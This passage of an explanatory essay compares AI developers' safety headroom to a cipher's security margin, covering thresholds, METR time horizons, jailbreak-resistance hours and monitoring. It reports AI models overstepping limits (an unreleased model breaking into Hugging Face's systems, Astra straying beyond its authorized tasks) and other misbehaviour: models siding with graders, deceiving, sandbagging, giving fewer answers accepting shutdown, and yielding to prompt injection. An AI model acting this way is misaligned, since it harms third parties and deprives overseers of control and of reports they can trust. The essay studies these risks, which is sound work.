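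The post warns against taking its details seriously, since it treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not and ignores several ways the two could interact. One reader objected that arithmetic is also useful on many tasks, so wide usefulness can't define reward-seeking. Another thought the model should include a penalty for learning each skill.

In December, a more general version followed in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking.

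If that is right, a developer can't check for the problem with a small trial run on a few kinds of task. The trial might fall below the threshold and show nothing, while the full run might cross it and produce the problem. Apollo Research had already changed its priorities by then. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that its research on scheming now concentrates on how trends in training shape behavior, because tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

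### More time to think

Thinking time is the easiest of the three to vary. The main positive result comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., January 2025), which tested attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini while letting them reason for different lengths of time. The models had no special training against these attacks. In one experiment the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and in another planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read. In many settings, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer.

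Extra thinking helped less with some harmful requests for which the rules left room for argument. Unlike arithmetic, where a model can check its answer, these requests raise questions that its rules leave open and that more reasoning can't settle. Attackers could also sometimes make a model think less than it should, or waste its effort on something irrelevant.

Attackers can also use more computation. Panfilov and colleagues cite studies in which attacks succeeded more often when attackers used more of it to generate them, and success rose in a regular way with the number of attempts.

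Gema and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using tasks they built so that longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one simple task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant detail about probabilities, and has to count the fruits. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring the distractions, but tended to treat a question that only resembled a famous puzzle as if it were that puzzle.

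One of their results bears directly on safety. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers about 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. These answers don't show what the model would do, and the researchers were looking for tasks on which more reasoning makes models do worse. Still, testing the model only with little reasoning would have given the more reassuring figure.

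The two studies are compatible, because the first mostly gave models a clear instruction to defend and the second gave them misleading material to think about. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2025) later found both effects within one kind of test. It confirmed that smaller open models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer, provided the attacker sees only the final answer. If the attacker can also read the reasoning, longer reasoning makes the models less safe, because harmful material can appear there even when the final answer is a refusal. If each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing harmful material, 1,000 words of reasoning would reveal some about 10% of the time, and 10,000 words about 63%.

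The rounds of a cipher don't have this weakness, because an attacker normally sees only the output of the last one. Anyone who could read the data after every round would need to break only a single round, so adding more rounds wouldn't make the cipher more secure.

### Which curves reverse

| What increases | What researchers measured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Results on the eleven contest tasks | Fell on four, fell and then rose on six, rose on one |
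| Ability | Success of jailbreaks | Fell slowly, then quickly, except for some early Llama models |
| Reinforcement learning | How far o3 sided with its grader | Rose on average, unevenly across tests |
| Stages of training | Tulu 3's resistance to jailbreaks | Highest after the second of four stages |
| Thinking time | Success of attacks when the right response is clear | Fell, often close to zero |
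| Thinking time | Success of attacks that can read the reasoning | Rose |
| Thinking time | Accuracy on misleading tasks | Fell |

The clear reversals are in the six U-shaped tasks and in Tulu 3, the model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested at four stages of training. In both cases, results from the weaker versions did not show where the trend would reverse. The contest's entrants had several model sizes to plot but saw only the falling half of the curve, and Tulu 3's first two stages showed only improvement.

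The other curves mostly kept one direction over the range that researchers tested, but this doesn't always make the weaker versions reassuring. For o3, the results got worse across four copies, a trend that a single early copy would not have shown.

Researchers predicted that trend by thinking about how training works. Højmark and colleagues expected it before they measured anything, because satisfying the grader earns a high reward in almost any task, and others had made similar arguments since 2022. People could also suspect, without a series of experiments, that a longer chain of visible reasoning will reveal more. They can use such arguments to predict that a curve will rise or change direction, but not to calculate its height, such as the 87% rate at which a late copy of o3 broke its promise.

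## How AI developers state their safety headroom today

When developers decide whether to release a model, they mostly test the full model instead of weakened versions of it. They then judge how far it is from the point at which they would no longer accept the risk. This distance is the model's safety headroom. Developers and outside testers state it in several units, none of which works quite like a cipher's rounds:

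| Margin | Unit | Where it runs out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security margin of a cipher | Rounds, or bits of work | An attack reaches every specified round | Published attacks on shortened versions |
| Compute buffer | Multiples of training computation | The model gains a dangerous ability | Tests during training, plus a forecast |
| Capability level | Named levels | The model reaches the level | Tests of the full model, plus judgment |
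| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | The model can do tasks of a chosen length | Success rates on tasks with known human times |
| Attacker effort | Hours of expert work | An attacker defeats the safeguard | Contests and hired attackers |

After a cipher's designer fixes the number of rounds, the margin shrinks only when attackers improve. A model's headroom in ability also shrinks each time its developer succeeds in building a better model.

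### A buffer measured in training computation

Anthropic once used a safety margin similar to a cipher's spare rounds. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules from September 2023, the company committed to test for dangerous abilities every time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. The tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from having those abilities. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

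A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer in computation. Its methods could not predict with confidence what the extra computation would add, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative forecasts later. A cryptanalyst can test the effect of one more round by adding it and attacking the result, but a developer can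 learn the effect of six times the computation only by training the larger model, which uses up the buffer.

Anthropic later described the distance in words. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it keep a model's existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a phrase about as precise as NIST's "adequate". In February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the whole policy, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

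Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It calls for strong arguments that the risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

The threshold for automating AI research does have numbers. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold to meet the second condition. A model's distance from this threshold depends on how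 fast its successors improve, so no test of the model alone can measure it.

### Named levels at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind builds its rules around critical capability levels, which are abilities that could cause severe harm without extra protections. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) used alert thresholds, which are test results showing that a model might reach a critical level before the next tests. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer. The September revision (Google DeepMind, 2025) still described early-warning tests as the core of the company's process, and said the company applies protections before a model reaches a critical level.

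Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, adds tracked capability levels in some areas, including one for stealth and situational awareness. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts this as an improvement but criticizes the company for relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Extra levels can give earlier warning, as attacks on five-round and six-round versions of a cipher do. But the levels have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from another to measure the distance between them.

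The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with High ability in a dangerous area, and during development as well for a model with Critical ability. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

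In one of the two events behind the rewrite, OpenAI misjudged its headroom. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models above a certain level of ability. This adds roughly 20% to the computation, about as much as two extra rounds would add to AES-128.

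The other event was the progress of a model called Astra, which OpenAI said on August 18 might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had, and that it was the first model to do so. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The two levels ranked severity but did not measure how quickly a model might move from one to the next.

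### Converting task length into months

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, offers a scale with a real unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers estimate how long an expert takes on each task, usually by timing people. They then run the model six times on every task, fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model takes, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

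METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

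Suppose a developer decides that a model with a horizon of 108 hours would need much stronger safeguards. If growth continues at a steady rate, the headroom in months is

months left = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current horizon).

The threshold is four times the current 27 hours, which is two doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the developer has 7.2 months, compared with 14 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

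The difference matters because safeguards take time to build. If the developer needed a year, the older rate would leave two months to spare, but at the newer rate a model would reach the threshold almost five months before the safeguards were ready. The equivalent for a cipher would be a security margin that halved because someone recalculated how fast cryptanalysts work, even though no attack had changed.

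METR has already revised the rate by changing its tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and removed or corrected some of the old ones. Here is what various published rates would mean for the same two doublings:

| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Months to 108 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019, original paper | 7 months | 14 |
| Trend since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 10.8 |
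| Trend since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 8.6 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.2 |
| Trend since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 5.8 |

Replacing the old tasks with the new ones cut the post-2023 estimate of headroom by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

### How much the months can be trusted

The estimate of headroom also depends on the starting point, which may be wrong even if the rate is right. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 27-hour figure were off by that much,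 the true headroom to 108 hours could be anywhere from 2.9 to 11.5 months.

Long tasks cause much of the uncertainty. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November rate, growth from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

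Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. When the result for Opus 4.6 appeared a few weeks later, she called her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether she was right to revise it.

The conversion also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Ciphers have similar flat stretches, such as Skipjack between 28 and 31 rounds. The formula should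 work better for long tasks than for short ones, provided that the steady pattern continues beyond the lengths he could test.

A model can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. If the odds of success halved each time task length doubled, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 20% of 108-hour tasks. For a task that could cause a catastrophe, a developer might reasonably set the threshold at a much lower success rate than 50%.

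Other critics think METR's chart makes models look too capable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most real work and need less background knowledge. A developer using the chart to estimate danger therefore has to judge whether the dangerous task is more like a well-defined software problem or an ordinary research job.

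METR has no comparable number of hours for work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR's staff rated new AI evaluations that models had designed. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

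### Expert hours needed to defeat a safeguard

All these measures describe what a model can do. Testers often measure how well its safeguards hold by counting the hours skilled people need to defeat them, much as Ehghaghi and colleagues counted computation.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that in more than 3,000 hours of attempts against an early version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. However, that version also refused many harmless requests. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them got through all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak.

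The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. That is a factor of about 42, or 5.4 bits, slightly more than the gain from one extra round in the toy cipher.

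Hours are a less stable unit than operations. A total of 3,700 hours across 339 people averages about 11 hours each, which doesn't show how long one determined expert would need. At an assumed $100 an hour, the total comes to $370,000, but one of the threats in Anthropic's policy is a weapons program with millions of dollars to spend. Success also spreads more easily than with a cipher, because anyone who learns a universal jailbreak may be able to use it until the developer fixes the problem, while an attacker who recovers one key has to start again for the next. Human hours will also become a less useful measure as AI models do more of the attacking, because success depends on the gap in ability between attacker and target.

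### Safety through lack of ability

Apart from expert hours, these margins measure ability more than safety. A model's time horizon doesn't measure whether it refuses harmful requests, so a developer could make the model much safer without changing its position on METR's chart.

This doesn't matter for an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe from a particular harm because it couldn't cause that harm if it tried. In the earlier invented example, a model with a 0.001 chance of being able to complete a harmful task would have a risk of at most 0.001, even if its safeguards always failed. The developer doesn't have to know whether the model is honest or how well it resists jailbreaks.

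Anthropic accepts such arguments at an early stage. In its policy, it asks for a case that a model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. When this risk is merely plausible, the case may be simple and rely heavily on the model's limited ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive.

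An outside assessment by METR (2026) accompanied the release of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR tested the model in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain. It also found the model substantially better than Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one coding task and information from Anthropic.

An inability argument requires an upper limit on what a model can do, but tests directly show only what it did. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its own tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. OpenAI's unmonitored model shows what can happen when such an estimate is wrong. Models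 may also underperform on purpose, and Anthropic's policy mentions that they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A model isn't necessarily dangerous when this kind of headroom runs out. A cipher is broken, at least on paper, once an attack covers all its rounds, but a model that has gained a dangerous ability may still have safeguards that work. The developer then has to show that they do.

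### Two decisions in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because Anthropic can either observe or expect the doubling of progress that the threshold requires.

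Anthropic's approach resembles Biham's estimates during the AES contest, which NIST criticized as partly guesswork. But a developer has more reason than a cryptographer to act on a forecast. If it waited for the rate of progress to double, it would have to build its protections while its models were already improving twice as fast. Acting on an expected doubling restores some of the warning time that the old compute buffer was meant to provide.

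Outsiders can't easily check such a forecast. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's estimate, whereas a cryptographer can read a published attack on seven rounds and test its parts.

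On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI had already announced that Astra's abilities met the Critical threshold and was preparing stronger safeguards for its release. The company could no longer argue that the model was unable to carry out cyberattacks, so how it behaved mattered more.

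The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because AI models develop new and complex behavior at each level of ability. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the month GPT-6.2 Astra came out, describes the protections the company relies on in the meantime. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them.
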